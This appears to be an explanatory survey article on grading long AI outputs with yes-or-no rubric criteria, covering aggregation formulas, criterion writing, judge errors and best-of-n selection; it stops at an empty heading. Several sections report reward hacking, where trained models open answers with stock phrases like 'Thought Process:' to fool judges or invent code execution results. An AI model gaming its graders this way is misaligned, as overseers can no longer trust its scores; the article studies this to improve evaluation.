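# Grading Long AI Outputs with Many Yes-or-No Criteria

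## What a rubric is and how it turns a long output into a score

In AI evaluation, a rubric is a list of criteria for judging outputs on one task, usually with a weight for each criterion. In the most fine-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether a medical answer says when to see a doctor. A judge, either a person or another language model, answers each question, and a fixed rule, called the aggregation, turns the answers into a single score. Developers use these scores to compare models on long, open-ended outputs and, increasingly, as the reward when training them.

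Rubrics are older than language models. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace them to educational measurement, where a rubric makes an implicit standard of quality explicit enough for different graders to apply it consistently. Their survey also borrows a distinction from that field. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a minimal proposition, so the judge decides only whether it holds, not to what degree. A rubric of yes-or-no criteria is atomic. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, is a well-known example.

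### Why long outputs resist automatic checking

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. To train the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek required math answers in a set format so that a simple rule could compare them with known solutions, and it ran the model's code against test cases. Training on these checks alone raised an early version's accuracy on a competition math test from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned scoring models in this part of the training because it had found that they are prone to exploitation in large-scale training.

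Research reports and replies to worried parents have no answer key. Many different replies would be good, and a reply can be good in one respect and bad in another. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning quality as qualities that all matter at once in medicine and science. The problem is worse for long texts, which have room for both a correct diagnosis and a dangerous dose, and a grader who gives a single verdict has to weigh one against the other somehow.

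Earlier methods scored long outputs poorly. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference answer. cameronrwolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that these metrics need a reference answer in every case and penalize good outputs that differ from it. A language model can instead read the output and give it a mark out of ten without a reference. Such judges agree with people fairly often, but they tend to favor longer outputs and their own, and the mark alone gives no reason. Developers can also train a reward model on pairs of outputs that people have compared. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models overfit to surface features like length and formatting and need many comparisons. They present the rubric as a middle ground between an answer key and an overall impression.

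### The weighted sum

Gunjal and colleagues write a rubric for a prompt $x$ as $k$ pairs of a weight $w_j$ and a criterion $c_j$. For an output $y$, the judge's answer $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the output satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

With positive weights, this score is the share of the available weight that the output earned, so it falls between 0 and 1. Dividing by the available weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale, but it does not make them equally hard. An output that scores 0.6 on a lenient rubric can be much worse than one that scores 0.6 on a strict rubric.

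Suppose a parent writes to a chatbot, "My baby has a fever," and two answers come back. The rubric for grading them has five criteria whose weights add up to 15.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks the age | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises fluids | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists warning signs | 3 | 0 | 1 |
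| **Score** | **15** | **8/15 ≈ 0.53** | **10/15 ≈ 0.67** |

Answer B scores higher even though it omits when to seek urgent care, because the points are added together and those from the lighter criteria make up for missing the heaviest one.

An answer key is the smallest possible rubric. When $k=1$, the weight cancels and the score is $c_1(x,y)$. For the question "What is 17 × 23?" the only criterion is that the final answer equals 391, and the output earns 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues formally remark that training on verifiable answers is the special case of rubric training with one criterion and an exact check. The same formula applies to arithmetic and medical advice, but the check is less reliable for medical advice because a judge must decide whether a paragraph "lists warning signs," which allows errors that comparing two numbers does not.

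Rubrics differ in how they set weights and combine answers. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and label each one, then chose a weight for each label by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, meaning errors to avoid. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighing to the judge. That variant did best overall in their training runs, but it doesn't show how the score was calculated. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the plain or weighted sum as the default way to combine answers and notes the drawback that strict yes-or-no answers leave many outputs tied. The fever rubric allows 32 patterns of answers but only 14 different scores. A reply that asks the age, advises fluids and lists warning signs but doesn't mention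 urgent care gets 8/15, the same as Answer A.

Grading this way also requires many verdicts. Grading sixteen answers to the parent's message on five criteria each takes 80 verdicts for a single prompt. Some developers send the judge a separate request for each criterion, and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the resulting growth in requests as a problem in its own right. The training setup in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead collects the verdicts on all criteria in one request.

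### Criteria for faults

All five criteria in the fever rubric give points for something the answer includes. Suppose a sixth criterion, with a weight of 5, checked whether the answer wrongly tells the parent to give an adult dose of a painkiller. Developers can count this fault in several ways.

Gunjal and colleagues turn the fault around. The criterion becomes "avoids recommending an adult dose", and an answer earns the weight like any other. Mahmoud and colleagues keep the fault as a fault, with a negative weight, and pay out its absolute value when the fault is absent:

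$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\,c_j+\sum_{w_j<0}|w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

The two versions give the same number. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the weight when the fault occurs and divides by the positive weights only, so a bad enough answer scores below zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, uses a veto in which a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit from the positive criteria.

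| Answer | Credit for avoiding the fault | Subtraction | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, no fault | 13/20 = 0.65 | 8/15 ≈ 0.53 | 8/15 ≈ 0.53 |
| Answer A with the adult dose | 8/20 = 0.40 | 3/15 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Passes all five, with the adult dose | 15/20 = 0.75 | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 | 0 |
| Blank page | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Giving points for avoiding the fault and subtracting points for committing it rank answers to the same prompt identically, because the fault lowers the score by five points either way and only the zero point and the scale change. The choice matters when someone averages scores over many prompts, because a blank answer gets a quarter of the marks if avoidance is credited and none if the fault is subtracted. The veto changes the ranking. Both sums place the complete answer with the dangerous dose above the faultless Answer A, while the veto places the answer with the dangerous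 dose last.

### From a score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer. A reward function assigns the answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer, so the method suits tasks where people recognize good work more easily than they write it. A reward that comes from a rubric is called a rubric reward.

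A reward of 0.53 means little alone, since the prompt may be easy or hard. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a widely used solution, group relative policy optimization. The policy writes several outputs to the same prompt (16 in the DeepSeek-R1 training, and also 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

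$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, which measures how widely they spread. The result, called the advantage, is positive for outputs that score above the group's average and negative for those below it. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. If Answers A and B are the whole group, the mean is 9/15 and the standard deviation is 1/15, so A gets −1, B gets +1, and training moves the policy toward answers like B. The advantages would be the same if B had scored 15/15, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. When all outputs in a group tie, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to learning. *RePO* (2025) describes this weakness for tasks that are too easy or too hard. Coarse yes-or-no scores make such ties more common.

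Best-of-n selection uses the same score without any training. The model writes $n$ outputs, the judge scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If A and B are the candidates, the parent gets B.

### Proxies and reward hacking

People who build a medical chatbot want parents to get good advice. No one can measure that directly on every answer, so they use the rubric score as a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the step from true objective to proxy as a lossy compression, because many different behaviors end up with the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may look alike to a flawed evaluator. Reward hacking occurs when optimization raises the measured reward while the quality behind it stagnates or falls. In the textbook case, a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonus items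 and never follows the course.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if, among the policies under consideration, one policy does better than another on the proxy but worse on the true reward. In the paper's example, which resembles a rubric, a robot cleans or skips each of three rooms, and the reward is a weighted sum. Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no change of cleaning plan raises it while leaving the owner worse off. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favors cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, leaving items out is harmless as long as their combined value does not exceed the value of any single item that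 stays in.

That condition is hard for a fever rubric to meet, because everything it omits, including whether the advice is true, would have to count for no more than the two points for fluids. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the comparison covers every policy that chooses at random among actions, a pair of rewards is safe only when one of them is constant. Their definition is deliberately strict, though, because a pair is unsafe if a harmful trade exists, even one that a given training run may never find.

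Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such a trade unfolds. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the true objective, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and then optimized against the proxies. The gold score first rose and later fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n selection. For best-of-n the curve fitted

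$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of how far selection has shifted the outputs from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at $\alpha/\beta$. They proposed the formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates per prompt and then tested it with up to 60,000. These proxies were learned reward models, and the "truth" was itself a model, so the numbers do not transfer to rubrics. The shape is still a reason for caution about any imperfect score, including one used only to choose among finished outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the point directly: with a flawed reward, picking the top-scoring response can make hacking worse.

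Optimizers can exploit a rubric through the judge's mistakes or through gaps in the list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study the judge's mistakes by planting known biases in the judge and observing when a policy begins to exploit them. Gaps in the list would remain even with a perfect judge. A list without such gaps is jointly sufficient, meaning that every output that passes all the criteria is a good one. The five-criterion fever rubric is not jointly sufficient, because an answer can score 15/15 and still recommend the adult dose.

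People overseeing AI systems will have to decide whether to accept long outputs from systems that know more than they do. One hope is to reduce each decision to yes-or-no judgments that a weaker judge can make reliably. Theorists have proved guarantees about yes-or-no questions for AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before such a judge. It is unclear how far those guarantees would hold when the judge has to accept or reject a whole report or a page of medical advice.

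## How standards are split into yes-or-no criteria

Criteria for a question about fever take a few minutes to write, but criteria for a research report or a difficult diagnosis require someone who knows what a good answer contains. Developers get that knowledge from experts, from a language model that reads the instruction or a reference answer, or from comparing better answers with worse ones. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) collects ten such methods in one software library and distinguishes methods that write a list for each task from methods that write one list for a whole dataset. A shared list takes less work to produce but makes a weaker reward. When Gunjal and colleagues graded responses to every prompt on the same four criteria (correct, complete, concise, useful), the trained model did worse than one trained with criteria specific to each prompt. Similarly, *RubricRAG* (2026)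 found that criteria people wrote for a particular query separated good answers from bad ones more accurately than coarser criteria did.

### Criteria from experts

OpenAI's HealthBench includes about 48,000 criteria written by physicians, an average of nearly ten per conversation. For 4,203 of the conversations, it also includes an ideal answer that licensed clinicians checked.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no criteria to grade much longer outputs. An AI agent has to reproduce the results of a machine learning paper from scratch and submit a whole code repository. The benchmark covers 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. For each paper, the team spent several weeks working with one of its authors to write a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. The next level might have one node for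 each contribution, and lower levels name specific experiments and settings. The team kept splitting requirements until it estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The requirements at the bottom, called leaves, are the yes-or-no criteria. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. The smallest tree has 94 nodes and the largest has 2,551.

Some leaves test whether the code for an experiment looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. Matching results alone would establish a replication, but Starace and colleagues added the first two kinds so that an agent gets partial credit for, say, writing correct code that it failed to run.

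Every node has a weight relative to its siblings, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. A leaf's share of the final score is therefore a product:

$$s_{\text{leaf}}=\prod_{v}\frac{w_v}{\sum_{u\in S(v)}w_u}.$$

Here $v$ runs over the leaf and every node above it except the root, and $S(v)$ contains $v$ and its siblings. If one contribution carries half the weight and has ten equal leaves, each leaf is worth 5% of the score. With fifty equal leaves, each is worth 1%, and the contribution is still worth half. But in a flat list with equal weights, splitting a requirement into more questions increases its share of the score.

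### Criteria from an instruction or a reference answer

Experts can spend weeks on each rubric for 20 tasks, but not for the tens of thousands of prompts in a training run, so developers have language models write the criteria. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, used the simplest method. They gave a DeepSeek-R1 model each instruction and asked for yes-or-no questions whose answers would all be yes if and only if the response was correct. Most lists had five to eight questions. This method suits instructions that state their own requirements, such as a word limit. For a medical question, the model must be able to answer the question before it can list what the answer must contain.

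Gunjal and colleagues gave the model a reference answer to use when writing criteria. Their two datasets hold about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid overcorrection is risky. The rubric has separate criteria for applying the formula, recommending about 150, and explaining why the first correction is only partial. A judge can check for the number without knowing any medicine, but it will also fail an answer that gives a different, defensible dose, because the criterion reproduces anything narrow or wrong in the reference.

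Gunjal and colleagues mean to phrase pitfalls, the criteria for faults, positively. But the pitfall in the same rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection" and has a weight of −1. The negative weight makes sense because the wording describes a fault. In the runs with fixed weights, however, pitfalls had a positive weight, so the same wording would give an answer credit for leaving the warning out. Pitfalls make up only 13% of the medical criteria, so such a mix-up would affect a small part of the score.

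When OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the criteria with reference answers in view, the model trained on them scored 35.9% on held-out HealthBench prompts, compared with 32.4% when o3-mini had no references and 34.8% when physicians wrote the criteria. A good reference answer therefore seems to be a workable substitute for an expert's list, at least when the result is graded with another expert-written rubric.

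### Criteria from better and worse answers

Writing criteria before seeing any answers requires foreseeing how answers will fail. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with sample answers instead. Four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters generated answers of varying quality to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model then read the answers, wrote yes-or-no questions about ways they could fail, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. The resulting dataset covers 130,000 instructions from real users.

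The researchers compared the method's lists with lists that the same large model had written from the instruction alone. On 50 instructions, they preferred the lists based on candidate answers in 56% of cases and the direct lists in 38%. The largest difference was in atomicity, meaning that each question tests one thing, where the candidate-based lists scored 90 and the direct lists 68. GPT-4o compared the lists on 500 instructions and also rated the candidate-based ones better overall, by 51% to 41%. The researchers found the candidate-based lists more comprehensive than the direct ones, but GPT-4o rated them less comprehensive.

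Weak answers reveal common mistakes but reveal little about what separates a good answer from an excellent one. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore also draws criteria from strong answers. It is a dataset of about 110,000 questions with rulesets for grading, known as rubrics, covering science, medicine, instruction following, writing and chat. Several models draft criteria for each question, using an example answer and a list of principles. A model merges the drafts and removes duplicates, then compares two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional. For example, it might add "Does the code handle an edge case in linear time?" to "Is the code correct?" In writing and medicine, the final lists average more than 30 criteria, although the principles call for 3 to 25. Even a strong model, Qwen3-235B, averages only about 0.6 on them.

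Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from each stage. Rubrics from a single model with no guidance led to a HealthBench score of 60.9. Adding the principles and the example answer raised it to 63.8, merging to 65.0, and comparing top answers to 66.2. They also kept the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues but wrote new criteria for them, and this change alone raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1.

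Checklists can be written directly from the instruction or by contrasting answers, and contrasting does not always work better. Zhou and Tan used both kinds of checklist to score 100 pairs of answers, each with one preferred answer. The directly written checklists scored the preferred answer higher in 75 pairs and the contrastive ones did so in 70, a gap too small to show which method is better.

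### Atomic, necessary and checkable

Dash and colleagues want each criterion to be necessary and verifiable as well as atomic. A necessary criterion is one that every correct response must meet, which rules out features that are merely nice to have. A verifiable criterion is one that the judge can answer by reading the instruction and the response.

Dash and colleagues use the example of an instruction to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". The good list has one question for each rule. They name four faults a list can have, and illustrate spurious and under-decomposed criteria with the questions shown below. The rows for over-decomposition and a missing constraint extend their example. The last column gives the score, with all questions weighted equally, for a reply with three bullet points about Paris, one of which contains "travel".

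| List | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Exactly three bullet points? Each about Paris? Avoids "travel"? | 2/3 |
| Under-decomposed | Mentions Paris and uses three bullet points? Avoids "travel"? | 1/2 |
| Over-decomposed | At least three bullet points? At most three? First about Paris? Second about Paris? Third about Paris? Avoids "travel"? | 5/6 |
| Spurious criterion | The good list, plus: Is the response engaging? | 3/4 or 2/4 |
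| Missing constraint | Exactly three bullet points? Each about Paris? | 2/2 |

The reply breaks one rule in every row, but its score ranges from half to full marks. The under-decomposed question also doesn't show which rule was broken, because a reply with two bullet points about Paris fails it just like a reply about Rome. In the over-decomposed list, five of the six questions test two of the three rules. The spurious question can lower the score of a dull reply that did everything the user asked. When the list omits a constraint, the faulty reply gets full marks.

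Flawed lists make training less effective. Dash and colleagues trained a model on lists from different writers but kept the same judge. They tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The model scored 73.9% before training. It reached 81.0% with lists it wrote itself before training, 84.0% with lists by DeepSeek-R1, and 86.6% with the true constraints from the training data. When a program also replaced the judge, it reached 87.2%. With this judge, the larger of the two they used, the flaws in DeepSeek-R1's lists lowered the score about four times as much as the judge's mistakes did.

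Necessity is the most debatable of the three properties. Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist so that a response is acceptable if and only if it passes every question, which rules out optional criteria. Gunjal and colleagues include optional criteria on purpose. When they kept only the essential ones, the trained model's HealthBench score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%, probably because outputs that meet all the essential criteria then get the same score. A list of only necessary criteria is better suited to deciding whether to accept an output, and a longer list with optional criteria is better suited to ranking outputs.

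Some criteria are precise but hard for a language model to check, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For these, Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write a small program and averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

### The case for splitting

The strongest argument for splitting a standard into criteria is that it gives the reasons for a grade, which a single mark leaves out. The criteria are written down before anyone grades an output, so a physician can dispute a criterion or its weight, and two developers who disagree can find the criterion they disagree about. After grading, the verdicts show where the output failed. In PaperBench, for example, the verdicts on the leaf criteria show whether an agent that scored 20% wrote the wrong code or never ran the right code.

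Holistic judges can also miss obvious failures. In an example from Viswanathan and colleagues, a judge gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a jumble of words from several languages. When asked whether each text was an accurate and complete translation, the same model gave the correct one a high mark and the jumble a low one.

Single questions are also easier to answer. A human expert can need tens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission, while each leaf should take less than 15 minutes. Dash and colleagues measured the effect on model judges by comparing their verdicts with those of a program. When a judge with 20 billion parameters graded each response as a whole, it approved 48% of the correct responses and rejected 66% of the incorrect ones. When it graded individual constraints, it recognized 87% of those that were met and 72% of those that were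 violated. A judge with 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

There is a statistical argument too. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4. If a judge gives $K$ verdicts and its errors are independent, the average of the verdicts satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar J)\le\frac{1}{4K},$$

so eight criteria cut the largest possible variance to an eighth. Dash and colleagues, who use this result to analyze the reward, point out that correlated errors reduce the benefit. They also note that the average no longer measures strict success, since a reply that breaks one rule of three still earns 2/3.

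Two problems weaken some of this evidence. First, recognizing that a response meets one constraint is easier than recognizing that it is fully correct. If errors are independent, a judge that is right 87% of the time on each criterion would pass all three criteria of a correct response only about 66% of the time. Second, the program is an imperfect standard for holistic judges. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user asks for two science fiction books and a closing phrase. A reply that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the program's checks, but a holistic judge may reject it because these books are political fiction. The comparison counts that rejection as the judge's mistake, even though the program didn't check the books' genre.

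In training, the advantage of splitting depended on the judge. With the smaller judge, checklist rewards led to 84.2% on IFEval, compared with 80.8% for holistic verdicts. With the larger judge, the holistic reward was slightly ahead, at 85.6% to 85.0%. In a test of telling clinicians' answers from deliberately worsened copies, Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that rubrics helped small judges most. But the judge in that test read the whole list and gave one rating, so the gain is stronger evidence for explicit standards than for separate yes-or-no verdicts.

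### From checklists to training rewards

Checklists were first used in this field to test whether models follow instructions. According to Chen and colleagues, developers relied mostly on overall judgments and preferences in the early years of language models, and by 2023 benchmarks and training methods had begun to spell out their standards. IFEval (2023) collected instructions for which a program can check compliance. InFoBench (2024) divided more open-ended instructions into separate requirements, and TICK (2024) had a language model write the checklist. In July 2025, two studies used such lists to train models. Viswanathan and colleagues used checklist scores to pick the better of two answers and trained on the resulting preferences, while Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. RubricHub (January 2026) provided lists for about 110,000 prompts.

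Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared rubric rewards with two simpler ones. In both simpler rewards, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, but in the second it also saw a reference answer. The best rubric variant, in which the judge also gives one overall rating, beat the rating made without a reference answer by a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

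The HealthBench gain is also a gain in rubric score. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy could improve on both just by learning to satisfy that judge. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is stronger evidence of better answers because that benchmark has an answer key, but it is multiple-choice and doesn't measure the quality of long text.

Another experiment on HealthBench prompts separates the rubric's contribution from that of the reference answer. The plain rating led to a score of 23.9%, a rating by a judge given a reference answer to 31.7%, rubrics made without references to 32.0%, and rubrics made with references to 35.9%. Rubrics clearly beat the plain rating, and the best ones beat the rating with a reference by about four points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses the rating with a reference, but its lead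 is 0.3 points.

Viswanathan and colleagues had a judge model answer each checklist question with a number from 0 to 100, and they averaged 25 such numbers to reduce noise. They kept the 40% of response pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring response. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They treated this as a sign of reward hacking and added a question to every checklist about whether the response addresses the request directly and in a fitting tone. That question combines two requirements, so it isn't atomic by their own definition.

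The table compares the result with two alternatives that used the same training procedure: the same judge without a checklist, and Skywork, a leading reward model at the time.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Before training | Judge alone | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Rules that a program checks | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | Share of requirements met | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
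| FollowBench | How often all constraints are met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | Win rate against another model | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | Win rate against another model | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only one of these three rewards that improved every result in the table. It did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which, like the training reward, break an instruction into requirements, so part of the gain there may reflect practice at being graded that way. The gain on IFEval, which does not rely on any model's judgment, was small. Under its strict scoring, the share of prompts with every rule met rose only from 72.5% to 72.6%. Skywork did better than the checklist on the two benchmarks that compare whole answers, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The paper's title therefore holds for following explicit constraints but not for overall preference.

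RubricHub shows the largest gap between measures. The 14-billion-parameter model, trained on its rubrics and on GPT-5.1 answers that had scored well on them, reached 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, the same model improved from 38.8 to 58.5, while GPT-5 scored 85.7.

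## How judge errors on single criteria become reward

Rubric scores depend on a judge's verdicts, some of which are wrong. A false positive is a pass for a criterion that the output doesn't meet, and a false negative is a fail for one that it does. Developers usually estimate how often each error occurs by comparing the judge with people or stronger models on a fixed sample of ordinary outputs. These estimates become too optimistic once outputs are selected by score, because a false positive raises an output's score and makes it more likely to be selected.

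### How selection collects mistakes

Suppose a model writes several answers to the parent's message about a fever, and every answer meets exactly three of the five criteria. To keep the arithmetic simple, each criterion is worth one point here. The judge never fails a criterion that an answer meets, but it passes an unmet one 10% of the time, at random. The judge therefore passes neither of an answer's two unmet criteria with probability 0.81 and both with probability 0.01. With best-of-n selection, the expected score of the winner is

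$$3+(1-0.81^{\,n})+(1-0.99^{\,n}).$$

| Answers written | True score of the winner | Expected score from the judge | Unmet criteria passed in the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.20 | 10% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.61 | 30% |
| 16 | 3 | 4.11 | 56% |
| 64 | 3 | 4.47 | 74% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, and an audit of randomly chosen answers would find a 10% false positive rate each time. But with 64 candidates, the judge has wrongly passed about three quarters of the unmet criteria in the answer the parent receives.

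In practice answers differ in quality, so selection also finds better ones. How the gains compare with the mistakes depends on how often the model writes a good answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which is about solutions to math problems, gives a formula for this. If a share $\alpha$ of outputs is correct, and the judge passes all of these and a share $\epsilon$ of the incorrect ones, then the share of passes that are false is

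$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

When $\epsilon$ is 5%, about 5% of passes are false if half of the outputs are correct, but 83% are false if only one output in a hundred is correct. Prompts that need many attempts before any output passes tend to be hard. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, they found more false positives on prompts that had needed more attempts. Language models doing the same check underestimated the problem.

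*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already found this pattern in code that passes its tests but contains subtle bugs. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to tasks where a false positive is more likely. If a false positive does enough harm relative to the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts is zero. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that false positives lower the success rate by at most the number of candidates times the average false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point with ten candidates, but with 1,000 candidates the limit reaches 100 points and no longer rules anything out.

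### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Best-of-n selection benefits from any false positive, including a lucky one. Training changes how likely the policy is to write certain outputs, so it can only build on errors that depend on something in the output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, explain why purely random errors do less harm. Let $r^*$ be the correct yes-or-no reward and $\tilde r$ the reward that the judge gives, with false positives at rate $\rho^+$ and false negatives at rate $\rho^-$. Then

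$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ +(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$. Correct outputs keep their lead over incorrect ones, but the lead is multiplied by the factor in brackets. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, for example, the factor is 0.7, so the policy still learns to produce correct outputs, but more slowly. With a fixed training budget, slower learning can also lead to a worse final model.

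Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors in the reward with systematic ones. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task a program can grade exactly, and deliberately added errors to the reward. Without errors, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors mostly delayed this rise. When the reward also accepted any output that contained the word "Certainly", the 7-billion-parameter model began its answers with that word, and its accuracy levelled off lower than without errors because nearly every output earned full marks. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the result of running it.

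Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to how often the rewarded behavior occurs at the start of training and whether outputs that contain it are better or worse than average. The judge's initial error rate poorly predicted how training would go. In one experiment, the reward accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting only wrong answers on one side halved the range of accepted mistakes, which lowered the initial error rate, but training went worse, especially for the larger model. The errors now consistently pushed the model's guesses in one direction, either too high or too low.

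These were arithmetic tasks with one check per output, but policies have also exploited such errors in real judges. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge could be fooled by stock opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong outputs but only 17% of a stronger model's. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an audit of fixed outputs may understate how often a policy finds exploitable false positives.

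### Training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked judge errors on single criteria through training, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and criteria from RubricHub on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they ran training once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge, keeping all other settings the same. Developers often use weak judges partly because strong ones like this cost considerably more to run. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the policy's outputs on the same criteria, but its grades were never used as rewards. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from the verdicts, not the list of criteria.

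They chose the training judges by comparing candidates with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field. All numbers in the table are percentages.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, medicine | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
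| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Every judge in the table wrongly passes criteria more often than it wrongly fails them. The three numbers for a judge in one field add up to 100, apart from rounding, so the false positive figure is a share of all verdicts. It therefore understates how often the judge passes a criterion that is unmet. The panel gave the untrained policy's medical answers about 25% of the available points. If about a quarter of the criteria were met, GPT-4o-mini passed about 14% of the unmet ones, and about 36% of its passes were wrong, even though it agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts. The same rough calculation suggests that about 18% of GPT-OSS-120B's passes were wrong.

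### The exploitation rate

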